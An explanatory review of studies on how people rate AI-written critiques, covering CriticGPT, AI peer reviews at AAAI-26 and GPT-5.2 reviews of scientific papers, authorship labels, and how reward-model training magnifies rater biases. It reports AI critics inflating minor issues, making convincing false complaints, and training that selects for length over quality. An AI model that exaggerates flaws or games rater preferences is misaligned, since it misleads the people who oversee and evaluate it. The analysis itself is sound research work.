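In the early 1980s the psychologist Teresa Amabile tested whether people think better of negative critics. According to The Dish's *(How does one describe being good at sucking at something?)* (2014), she took two book reviews by the same *New York Times* reviewer and made a positive and a negative version of each. She showed excerpts to 55 students without naming the reviewer. The students thought the negative reviewer was less warm and more cruel, but much more intelligent.

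*Brilliant but Cruel* (Amabile, 1983) found that negative reviewers seemed more intelligent, competent and expert even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review higher, according to its abstract, quoted in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*. This at least partly rules out the possibility that the harsh versions seemed smarter because they contained better arguments. Kervyn (2016) describes a possible mechanism, the "compensation effect", in which judging someone to be less warm leads people to judge them as more competent, and vice versa.

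The study is small and old, and direct replications are hard to find. The students also judged the reviewer rather than the review, and a reader can think a critic is clever without finding the criticism useful. Later studies that asked about the feedback itself found no benefit from harshness:

- In *Pride and prejudice*, a study of human-written peer reviews, evaluators rated harsher reviews as slightly less constructive (a correlation of −0.16). Constructiveness was much more closely related to how detailed a review was (0.77).
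- *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) tested the effect of adding a positive summary, written by an AI, to critical feedback. People thought that the feedback and the reviewers were fairer, but not that the feedback was more useful or less useful, or that the reviewers were more or less expert.
- Krings, Jacobshagen and colleagues, in *Subtly offending feedback*, found that student observers considered feedback less fair when it made mistakes look disproportionately serious.

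These results suggest that a harsh tone can make a critic seem cleverer but doesn't by itself raise helpfulness ratings. None of these studies compared true complaints with false ones, so they don't show whether harshness makes a false complaint more believable.

Style can still decide between two critiques that raters consider equally sound. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked disabled participants to compare two sets of notes on short stories about disabled characters, one from GPT-4o and the other from people with disabilities. Each set identified prejudiced phrases, explained the problem and suggested a correction. Participants agreed equally with both but significantly preferred the AI's, citing its consistency and accessible style. Those are legitimate reasons to find a critique more helpful, but someone who saw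 only the preference might wrongly conclude that the AI had been right more often.

### A real flaw among inflated warnings

The earlier CriticGPT sample about file access shows how a correct complaint can make weaker ones seem more credible. CriticGPT made four comments on a program that checks only whether a file's path begins with "/safedir" before opening it.

The first is correct and important. The path "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" also begins with "/safedir", so the program would open a file it should refuse. CriticGPT also wrote that a user could place a link inside the folder that leads to a file elsewhere. This is also true, but the function it named as a fix only compares the text of the two paths, so it would stop the first trick but not the link.

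The second comment objects that the program opens files for reading only, and warns that opening files "without a specific mode" could create vulnerabilities. But the program does specify a mode, and read-only is the safest one. At most, this makes the program less useful to someone who wants to write to a file.

The third comment is a warning that printing error messages could reveal sensitive details, and that catching every kind of error in the same way could create security risks. Both points are reasonable general advice, but CriticGPT didn't identify any secret that this program would reveal. The last comment contains no new complaint, only the statement that "these issues must be addressed", which makes the general advice seem as serious as the real security hole.

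A rater who verifies the first comment has good reason to trust the critic, and may then accept the others without checking them. McAleese and colleagues' form has no question about exaggeration. A rater could mark the second comment as a nitpick, because it is minor, or as a false complaint, because it misdescribes the program. If the rater chooses neither, the exaggeration can affect only the overall score.

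It can be even harder to tell which comment is wrong. In another sample, CriticGPT reviewed a short, human-written encryption program. One comment warns that the program loads its encryption library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library. Another warns that the program discards the authentication tag, a code that would show whether someone had altered the message. Both comments sound certain. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in the sample is a false complaint, but they don't say which.

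The warning about the tag is correct because the program discards the tag and never checks it. The warning about the name is harder to judge. The two Python libraries can clash if someone installs both, but a program that uses only the newer one can safely use either name. To rate this short critique properly, a rater has to know how authenticated encryption works and some of the libraries' history.

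### Accurate complaints with the wrong severity

The scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues could add comments in their own words, and 260 of these described a weakness of the AI reviewers. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI treated normal practice in the field as a flaw. Another 46 were the complaints about harsh or out-of-scope demands mentioned in the previous section. Together, these make up 38% of the 260 comments.

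In one example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper from CERN, the European physics laboratory, for leaving out details of its analysis, which supposedly made it "infeasible even in principle" for outsiders to reproduce. The scientist who rated the complaint agreed that the details were missing, but called the complaint irrelevant to this paper. CERN keeps those details internally, and physicists don't expect such a paper to include them.

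Only a rater who knows what particle physicists normally publish can tell that the complaint overstates the problem. Checking it against the paper won't reveal the error, because the details really are missing, the quotations are real, and the objection would be serious in many other fields.

These comments can be consistent with the severity ratings, in which all three models did better than the top-rated human reviewers, because a model can raise more important points than people do on average and also exaggerate more often. The human averages include many notes about typos and style, which lower the average but don't alarm anyone, while the models had instructions to report only significant problems. About a third of GPT-5.2's correct complaints were rated below "Significant", but it presented them as some of the most important problems in the paper.

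Commenting was optional, so the number of comments doesn't show how common each weakness was. There were also only a hundred comments, compared with nearly 1,400 ratings of AI-written complaints.

### How often are the complaints correct?

Kim and colleagues averaged the scientists' ratings across papers, giving each paper equal weight:

| Reviewer | Correct complaints | Average severity of correct complaints (0 to 2) |
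|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewers | 92.3% | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 |
| Lowest-rated human reviewers | 79.1% | 1.30 |

All the differences between the models and the top-rated human reviewers were statistically significant, although GPT-5.2's difference in correctness was only just significant. No model differed significantly in correctness from the lowest-rated human reviewers.

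The scientists seem to have cared about correctness when they chose the best and worst human reviewers. Their favourites scored 13 percentage points higher than the lowest-rated reviewers on correctness but only 0.09 higher on the severity scale. However, the scientists had just marked each complaint as correct or incorrect, a check that a rater in a hurry might skip. The result shows that experts prefer accurate reviews once they know which reviews are accurate.

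Raters could not reliably spot a false AI-written complaint by checking whether any of the three human experts had made it too. An AI judge found that about a quarter of the AI-written complaints had no human counterpart. The scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the complaints that matched a human one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among the correct complaints, a smaller share of those without a human counterpart were highly significant (57.6% against 63.5%).

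Another 37 of the scientists' comments described complaints that something was missing from a paper when it was there. One was the false complaint about air pollution models described earlier. Anyone who finds the right passage can refute this kind of complaint, unlike GPT-5.2's CERN complaint, which can mislead a rater who doesn't know the field. But finding the passage takes work, because the manuscripts averaged 8,800 words and most came with supplementary files. The air pollution complaint also looked well supported because it quoted a real sentence from the paper, even though the paper dealt with the problem elsewhere.

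### Tests against known flaws

Expert judgements can be wrong, so the most informative tests are those where the answer is known in advance. Saunders and colleagues knew the flaws in the deliberately misleading summaries they used in the 2022 experiment, where the critic's help raised the share of these hidden flaws that labellers found from 27% to 45%. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much larger or smaller than 18 points.

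The writers rejected 29% of the other complaints from labellers with help and 27% of those from labellers without it. Labellers with help edited only about 15% of the model critiques they used, so they mostly endorsed the model's own text. This suggests that the critic didn't mislead labellers much more often than they made mistakes on their own.

Callaham's 1998 study of medical reviewers, published in *JAMA*, connects ratings with known flaws more directly. A journal's editors rated 4,161 human-written reviews from 1 to 5. Separately, 124 of the reviewers received a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. Reviewers with higher average ratings found more of these flaws (a correlation of 0.53), and highly rated reviewers found twice as many as poorly rated ones.

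Goldberg and colleagues take this as a sign that ratings may capture some objective qualities of a review, and it is probably the best evidence that they do. But the ratings were averages over about ten reviews per person, and a rating of a single review would probably predict much less. The test also counted only the flaws that reviewers found, so a reviewer who found many real flaws but also made many false complaints would have done well.

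Two tests from the CriticGPT project gave different results. In the first, the re-rating of "flawless" ChatGPT answers described earlier, contractors who saw a critique reporting a problem lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases, compared with 6% without a critique. They didn't lower it substantially in the other 76%, so they weren't accepting every complaint as serious.

But nobody independently verified which of the reported problems were real. The reward model's predictions of contractors' ratings provide some indirect evidence. When the team prioritized answers whose critiques had high predicted ratings, contractors found more problems and fewer false complaints, so the ratings must have contained some information about correctness, at least as contractors judged it.

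The second test had an objective answer. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, in which one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors saw a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to decide which solution worked, without being able to run the code. The critiques, which came from an early version of CriticGPT, did not significantly improve the contractors' accuracy.

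The team suspects that the critic was too weak. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs. The critiques might also have helped in some cases and done harm in others. If a critique of the failing solution led 10% of contractors to the right choice, and a false complaint about the working solution led another 10% to the wrong one, the average would show no effect even though the critiques had changed one choice in five.

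For the planted bugs, contractors could check each critique against a description of the bug. In the programming test, they had to work out which complaints were true, and the critiques didn't measurably help. Today's stronger critics might do better, but they can also write more convincing false complaints.

### Good critiques of bad work and misleading critiques of good work

Saunders and colleagues explain why ordinary ratings can't show whether labellers notice that a critique is wrong. A labeller may accept a valid critique of a poor answer or a misleading critique of a good one. In both cases the critique seems plausible, so the labeller believes the answer is flawed and gives it a lower score. If the labeller can't check the critique, the score doesn't show which case occurred.

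How often a convincing complaint is true depends on the quality of the reviewed work as well as on the critic. Let *q* be the share of work that has a serious flaw. Let *h* be the chance that the critic makes a convincing and correct complaint about flawed work, and *m* the chance that it makes a convincing but false complaint about sound work. If we ignore false complaints about flawed work, the chance that a convincing complaint is true is:

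$$\frac{qh}{qh + (1-q)m}$$

Suppose that *h* is 80% and *m* is 40%, so the critic is twice as likely to make a convincing complaint when there really is a flaw:

| Share of work with a serious flaw | Chance that a convincing complaint is true |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 18% |

The critic and the raters are the same in every row. As the reviewed work improves, false complaints come to make up most of those that convince people, because there is more sound work to complain about. A critic that performed well on a weak model's faulty programs could therefore mislead people about a strong model's better programs, unless it also learned to raise fewer objections to sound work.

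In the 2022 check, the writers judged only complaints about summaries they had deliberately made misleading, so every summary had at least one real flaw. The check therefore can't show how often labellers accepted a false complaint about a sound summary.

An alarming complaint may also lead people to find support for it. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* reports two experiments in which experts scored research proposals and then saw scores they believed came from other experts. They changed their own scores more when the other scores were lower than when they were higher by a similar amount. Their comments showed that lower scores also made them look harder for further weaknesses. They saw only scores, but a severe critique might have a similar effect. Most work has some weaknesses, so a rater who looks for them will usually find some, and may then think the critique was right even if its own complaint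 was false.

Saunders and colleagues therefore want a critic that can explain real flaws but can't make a convincing case against a sound answer. Testing the second requirement calls for answers known to be sound, such as a program that passes a thorough set of tests, and raters who don't know that it passed. The share of false complaints these raters accept would be a direct estimate of *m*.

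## Does it matter who rates the critique and who is thought to have written it?

Most of the raters described so far judged critiques of other people's work. In practice, the reader of a critique often wrote the program or paper it criticizes, and often knows whether a model wrote the critique. Either fact can change how the reader rates the same critique.

### Authors rating reviews of their own papers

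In the NeurIPS 2022 project by Goldberg and colleagues, 3,429 authors rated the human-written reviews of up to two of their own papers. The more positive a review was about the paper, the higher the authors scored it. The other raters showed no strong trend of this kind, whether they had reviewed the paper, overseen its reviewing or never handled it.

Earlier studies had found the same pattern among authors, but it could have innocent explanations. Good papers may attract better reviews, and reviewers who dislike a paper may write shorter or hastier ones. The team therefore looked for pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection, that met three conditions:

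- The same author rated both reviews, and both were about the same paper.
- The longer review was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one.
- At least two people other than the paper's authors had rated each review, and their average scores for the two reviews were within one point of each other.

Across 418 such pairs, authors scored the favourable review an average of 1.41 points higher on the seven-point scale. The favourable review scored higher in 82% of pairs, counting ties as half (τ = 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.85). In the padding trial, nearly tripling a review's length raised its score by only 0.56 points.

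The first condition rules out differences between papers and between strict and lenient authors, who vary in strictness more than other raters do. The second removes most of any length effect. The third limits how much the two reviews can differ in quality, as judged by other people. Even if those people had rated every favourable review a full point higher, 0.41 points would remain unexplained. But an average of two or three ratings is noisy, so some pairs probably met the third condition by luck. The lack of a trend among the other raters is better evidence that favourable reviews were not simply better.

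The authors may have been right to rate unfavourable reviews lower, but it seems more likely that a bad verdict lowered their opinion of the whole review. They know their papers best, and may be the only people to notice that a reviewer who recommended rejection had misread a proof. That could explain why they gave unfavourable reviews lower marks for understanding, by 1.12 points on the scale from −2 to 2. But they also gave them lower marks for coverage (0.97 points), constructiveness (1.15) and substantiation (1.28). A misread proof is a poor explanation for the lower coverage marks, because anyone can check whether a review discusses the required topics. The authors had nothing to gain by marking a review down, since their ratings couldn't affect whether the paper was accepted.

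A model-written critique usually doesn't recommend acceptance or rejection, but a list of severe flaws reads much like a recommendation to reject. If developers react as these authors did, they will give the lowest ratings to the comments that most threaten their work, including correct ones.

### An AI review for every paper

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial of model-written reviews. All 22,977 papers that entered full review at AAAI-26, an AI conference, received one review from a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5, as well as at least two human reviews. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The finished review carried a clear AI label and gave no score or recommendation.

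Authors and committee members could fill in a questionnaire about each review, human or AI. (The committee consists of the reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them.) They marked their agreement with each statement on a scale from −2 to 2. The survey received 5,834 responses, and the AI reviews did better on six of the nine criteria that applied to both kinds of review. These are the largest gains and all three losses, with positive numbers favouring the AI reviews:

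| Criterion | AI compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

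CriticGPT had much the same strengths and weaknesses compared with people. In written comments, respondents often complained that the AI reviews were too long, focused too much on minor points and judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

Overall, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had caught something a human reviewer would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their view of the paper. Evidently, many reviewers found the AI reviews useful even though the reviews did not change their minds.

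The team also planted 783 errors in published papers. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the model. This partly supports the high marks for identifying technical errors, but no human reviewers took the same test. Also, when two people checked a sample of 35 planted errors, they agreed that only 22 were errors a reviewer ought to raise.

### Who answered the survey, and what did they know?

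Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. This may be partly because authors dislike unfavourable reviews. Only the human reviews came with recommendations, so an author upset by a low score could not blame the AI for it. Disappointment about the final decision can't be the whole explanation, because authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected. Committee members may also have rated the human reviews generously because their colleagues wrote them.

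The overall figures also combine groups of very different sizes:

| | Responses about AI reviews | Responses about human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 575 | 2,500 |
| Committee members | 1,434 | 1,325 |

Authors supplied 29% of the responses about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews, which biases the comparison if authors are harsher raters in general. If they scored every review 0.5 points lower than committee members do, the average would fall by 0.14 points for AI reviews and 0.33 for human reviews. AI reviews would then appear 0.18 points better even if there were no real difference. An effect of this size could hide part of the AI reviews' losses, but it couldn't explain the gain of 0.67, which would require authors to be 1.8 points harsher. Comparing AI and human reviews separately among authors and among committee members avoids this problem.

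Self-selection is harder to correct. Authors gave 575 responses about AI reviews, about one for every 40 papers. People with strong feelings about AI, in either direction, were probably more likely to respond. Of the respondents, 57.8% said they had expected the AI reviews to be useful and 16.8% said they had not, but they reported these expectations after reading the reviews.

The visible label could have raised or lowered the ratings of the AI reviews. Some respondents may have held the AI reviews to a lower standard, since 55.6% said the review showed abilities beyond what they had expected from AI. Others may have distrusted the review before reading it.

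Two smaller surveys also asked people about feedback on their own work that was labelled as AI-generated. The review article *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which 308 researchers rated AI feedback on their papers. 57.4% found it helpful, and 82.4% found it more beneficial than some human reviews. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most researchers can remember a bad review to compare the feedback with. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), 51 reviewers rated AI feedback on reviews they had written. They were lukewarm, giving it 4.51 out of 7 for relevance and 4.24 for usefulness, where 4 is neutral.

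### Rating your own critique

Raters may also judge critiques they wrote themselves. In CriticGPT's main training task, each contractor ranked four critiques, one of which came from their own notes on the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically rated this critique higher than independent raters did, though they occasionally admitted that a model's critique was more helpful.

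The form didn't say who had written each critique, but people can recognise their own words. Pride may explain the inflated ratings. The notes may also have seemed clearer to someone who already understood the bug.

This doesn't affect the published comparisons between CriticGPT and human reviewers, because the team made sure no contractor rated their own critiques in them. But the comparisons with inflated ratings were part of the reward model's training data.

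### The same feedback under different labels

Researchers measure the effect of an authorship label by showing people the same text and changing only who they say wrote it. Most of these experiments use feedback on students' work, which resembles a critique but often includes praise.

Thomas and Duran (2023), in *Fallible feedback*, asked 477 participants to judge the accuracy of feedback on writing samples. Some of the feedback was accurate, some inaccurate and some ambiguous. The researchers described the tutor as either a person in training or an AI still under development, to test whether people would judge the two alike if they expected mistakes from both. Participants were still more likely to call identical feedback inaccurate when they thought an AI had written it, and they were more confident in that judgement.

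*Who Gives Feedback Matters* (Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and colleagues, 2025) found that 472 students in real courses rated AI feedback lower, and preferred human feedback more strongly, after being told whether an AI or a human had written it. In a companion paper, *Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026), experts found AI and human feedback about equally good, but students' ratings depended more on how credible they found the provider than on the quality of the feedback.

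One reason may be that people value effort. In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, 282 US college students rated the same message as more useful and easier to act on when it was labeled as coming from an instructor. They also thought the instructor had invested more in it, which accounted for the difference in usefulness ratings, while their opinion of AI's competence did not. However, the label made no significant difference to how much students engaged with revising their work.

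However, the label can matter less than the text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice rather than critiques. Advice labelled as human scored 3.91 and advice labelled as AI scored 3.60, but advice actually written by AI scored 4.05, against 3.46 for advice written by humans. Honest labels would therefore shrink the AI's lead from 0.59 points to roughly 0.28.

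*Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. In the study, 91 students rated feedback before and after learning its source. They generally found AI feedback, and human feedback that an AI had improved, more useful and objective than purely human feedback. After they learned the sources, only the purely AI-written feedback seemed less genuine to them than before.

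### Do people mark down AI, or go easy on humans?

If people rate a text lower under an AI label than under a human one, they may be too harsh on the AI or too lenient towards the human. An experiment can only distinguish these if it includes a third group that sees no label.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, included such a group. They showed 505 people comments on news articles, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as the argument that a practice must be good because it is traditional. Participants rated the logic of each comment from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the faulty comments:

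| Label | Average rating of faulty comments |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

The human label made people much more forgiving of unsound comments, while the AI label hardly changed their judgement compared with no label. The labels made no such difference for sound comments. Participants who saw either of the two human labels also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, so they may have checked the arguments less carefully.

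If people read critiques the way they read news comments, they would find a false complaint most convincing under a human expert's name. A comparison with visible labels would then favour human critics, because raters would overlook more of their mistakes. But judging a news comment requires no special knowledge, and someone who can't read code may find a false complaint about a program equally plausible under any label.

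### Experiments that found little or no effect

Other experiments found that the label had little influence on ratings. In *Quality counts?*, Ruwe and Kuklick (2026) gave 173 university students good and poor feedback labelled as coming from an educator or a language model. The students preferred the good feedback regardless of the label, although they trusted the provider less when they thought it was a model.

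In *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* (Yu, 2026), 52 advanced learners of Chinese read identical AI-written comments on an essay. Those who thought a teacher had written the comments rated them slightly higher on all seven scales, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A study this small could have detected only a fairly large effect. The group with the AI label made more revisions to the essay, possibly because they felt freer to experiment when no teacher was judging them.

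Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tested 148 people in an online programming tutorial. The same model wrote the feedback for everyone. People who believed it came from a human teaching assistant rated its helpfulness 4.44 out of 5 on average. People who knew it came from an AI, and had waited equally long for it, rated it 4.21. The difference was not significant.

But 23 of the 50 people told that a human was helping them didn't believe it, and the 4.44 excludes them. These doubters wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew from the start that they were dealing with an AI, and more of them said they had skimmed the feedback. The two groups may already have differed, although they looked alike in the data collected beforehand. Experiments that don't check whether participants believe the label may underestimate its effect, because some people in the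 "human" group are rating what they think is AI feedback.

These results are compatible with a modest preference for human labels, since Yu's learners and the believers in the programming tutorial leaned that way in their ratings. But they are evidence against the idea that an AI label ruins the reception of good feedback.

Among programmers, what people say about AI-written work and how they treat it seem to differ. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, 64.9% of whom said that they initially trusted AI-written code changes less than human-written ones. The same paper describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to some code. Whether the label said "human" or "AI" had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was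 more complex. In the experiment in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), reviewers were influenced by the author's seniority but not by a note saying that the author had used AI. Both experiments tested labels on code rather than on critiques of it.

This evidence suggests that the visible label in the AAAI-26 survey is unlikely to have created the AI reviews' advantage and may have reduced it. But most of the experiments that found a penalty involved students, and AI researchers who chose to answer a survey about AI reviews may have reacted differently.

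### Guessing the source

Raters who aren't told who wrote a critique can still guess, and they often guess wrong. In one course studied in *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students correctly identified 81% of human feedback but only 51% of the feedback from a large language model. The quality of the feedback may mislead them, since earlier research summarised in *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) found that students tend to credit good feedback to human experts, whoever wrote it.

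*Beauty Is Human* (2026) shows how closely guesses about authorship can follow ratings, though for poems. Readers who had no information about who wrote the poems guessed correctly only 47% of the time. Yet they rated poems they thought were human-written 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale than poems they thought were AI-written, after adjustment for differences between the poems. Suspecting that an AI wrote a poem may have lowered their ratings, or they may have assumed that a human wrote the poems they liked. Both explanations are possible because readers rated each poem before giving their guess.

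The contractors in the CriticGPT study didn't know who had written each critique, but they may have recognised the models' critiques by their length or style. The 62.8% preference for CriticGPT understates how much they liked its content if they thought less of critiques they suspected were AI-written, and overstates it if they assumed that a model would be more thorough.

### Attitudes to AI and the effort of disagreeing

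Raters also bring general opinions about AI to their ratings. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of these opinions in an experiment with 2,784 people, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. This is similar to rating a critique, because the participants had to decide whether to accept or reject an AI's claim. The researchers chose the figures, so they knew which were wrong.

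Some of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation at least a week earlier. Those with a more negative view of AI rejected more of its figures, both wrong and correct, but were more accurate overall than those with a favourable view. Participants who hadn't taken the earlier survey performed much like those with a favourable view.

It would be a mistake to conclude that sceptics make better raters in general. Of the seven figures that counted towards the results, four were wrong, which rewards suspicion. Suppose that a sceptic misses 20% of wrong claims and rejects 40% of correct ones, while an enthusiast does the reverse. Their accuracy then depends on how often the AI is wrong:

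| Share of claims that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (four in seven) | 71% | 69% |
| 13% | 63% | 77% |

The second row uses the share of GPT-5.2's complaints that scientists in Kim and colleagues' study marked as incorrect. The sceptic is the worse judge when the critic is usually right, because most of the complaints they reject are true. The balance of opinion among raters can therefore raise or lower a critic's score even if their knowledge of the subject stays the same.

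Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right value. The second group rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66% for the first group), and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference.

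Willingness to disagree also helped little without the necessary knowledge. Participants caught 82% of errors they could find by comparing two numbers, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. False complaints in a critique are probably also harder to catch when recognizing them takes specialized knowledge.

If a rating form asks for an explanation only when a rater calls a complaint false, raters will probably call fewer complaints false. The CriticGPT form avoided this by always asking for a rationale. But no form can make rejecting a complaint as easy as accepting it, because a rater can accept it without doing anything further but usually has to investigate the critiqued work to reject it.

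## What happens when a critic is trained on these ratings?

A small rater bias makes a comparison between two critics slightly wrong. It can do more harm when a developer trains a critic on the same ratings, because the critic learns to write whatever earns high marks and then does so in every critique.

### From ratings to a reward model

McAleese and colleagues turned ratings into training in four steps:

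1. A critic wrote several critiques of the same program.
2. Contractors rated the critiques on the form described earlier.
3. The team trained a reward model to predict how contractors would rank critiques overall.
4. The critic wrote new critiques, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the critic so that high-scoring critiques became more likely.

Force Sampling Beam Search, which uses the same reward model, came after these steps.

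The reward model learned only from the overall ranking. Contractors also answered separate questions about nitpicks and false complaints, but a false complaint could lower the reward only if it had lowered the contractor's overall score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, describe the usual way to train a reward model. It gives each text a score *r*, and the difference between two scores predicts which text a rater will prefer:

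$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula that predicts raters' choices from reward scores is the Elo formula in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. If one critique scores a point higher than another, the formula predicts that raters will prefer it 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The formula doesn't account for why a rater preferred a critique, so if confident critiques tend to win, confidence can earn a higher score whether or not it helped anyone.

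CriticGPT's reward model also learned from ratings of ordinary ChatGPT answers. The team used all its critique comparisons and as much ChatGPT data as it could, because this mixture predicted critique ratings best. People's preferences about ordinary answers may therefore have influenced the critic too.

Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its starting point. A number *β* sets the strength of this limit, and in theory the best possible result is:

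$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{r/\beta}$$

If one critique scores two points higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 7 when *β* is 1 and by about 55 when *β* is 0.5.

### How selection magnifies a small bias

An invented example shows what this does to a bias. Suppose that raters score critiques as follows:

$$\text{rating} = \text{quality} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{length}$$

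Quality and length are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The bias is modest. Length accounts for a fifth of the variation in ratings, and a rater comparing two random critiques prefers the longer one about 65% of the time.

Suppose a system generates 16 critiques and keeps the one with the highest rating. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Ratings have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12, so the selected critique's rating is on average about 1.97 points above the mean. For each extra point of rating, a critique has on average 0.8 standard deviations more quality and 0.4 more length. The selected critique therefore gains an average of 1.58 standard deviations of quality and 0.79 of unwanted length.

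| Critiques to choose from | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.12 |

A gain of 0.79 makes the winner longer than about 79% of all critiques. The bias reduces quality only slightly in this case, since choosing on quality alone would have gained 1.77.

The balance changes if the candidates are nearly equal in quality. Suppose a better critic writes critiques whose quality has a standard deviation of only 0.25, while their length varies as much as before. Choosing the best of 16 now gains 0.20 points of quality and 1.58 of length, so most of the selection is for length even though the raters haven't changed. A bias that did little harm while critics were weak could therefore become the main influence on which critiques are selected as critics improve.

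Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In the original example, the formula with *β* gives an increase of 1/*β* in average quality and half as much in average length. Weakening the limit by lowering *β* makes both increases larger.

### Evidence from ordinary answers

Studies of ordinary answers and stories suggest that models trained on human preferences learn the biases in them. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) found that much of the improvement in reward during training came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the benefits of training with human feedback over imitation alone. The study attributes the problem mainly to reward models, which easily pick up length biases in preference data.

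*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports a similar effect in creative writing. A model trained against a standard reward model wrote responses about 50% longer than a model trained by imitation did, and its unnecessary explanations and self-praise were more than three times as long. With a differently designed reward model, responses were only 3% longer than with imitation, and the explanations were less than half as long.

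Developers can try to reduce such errors by training several reward models and combining their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with groups of five models. The models in a group had similar accuracy on ordinary test data but often disagreed about which answer was best. Two models that differed in their initial training picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Combining the scores gave better results than using a single model, but it couldn't remove errors that all five shared. Models trained to write good summaries still became too wordy, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

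Another approach is to look for the ratings that caused the bias. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether giving more weight to each rating would make a reward model worse at predicting a small set of trusted comparisons. If the preferred answers in the trusted set are all short and helpful, the method flags ratings that seem to reward length. When human annotators checked 100 flagged ratings from a public dataset, they judged 47 to be wrong. The method had picked out the most suspicious cases, so this doesn't mean that nearly half of the dataset is wrong.

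### What did training do to CriticGPT?

Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT's critiques more concise than ChatGPT's, with fewer false complaints and sometimes less coverage, though these studies might lead one to expect longer critiques.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage partly to CriticGPT's caution and partly to its having had less training than ChatGPT. To separate the two, they trained a version of ChatGPT in a set-up closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT was more precise and more comprehensive than this version, so training on critique ratings seems to have improved the critic overall.

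The contractors' instructions, which discouraged long lists, probably explain some of the caution, but nobody trained a second critic on ratings collected without them.

Training also unintentionally taught the critic to leave out many types of error. Most of its training data came from code with planted bugs, and the omitted types were rare among those bugs. As a result, the critic did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. This could have happened even if the contractors were unbiased, because training would rarely have rewarded the critic for mentioning those types of error.

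Disagreement between raters can also harm training. The team suspects this is why the critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs.

If raters make independent mistakes, the information in each comparison is roughly proportional to 2 × agreement − 1. If agreement fell from, say, 75% to 60%, that figure would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the reward model would need about 2.5 times as many comparisons to learn the same thing. More data might therefore have closed some of the gap, and the team limits its conclusion to the amount of computing power it used.

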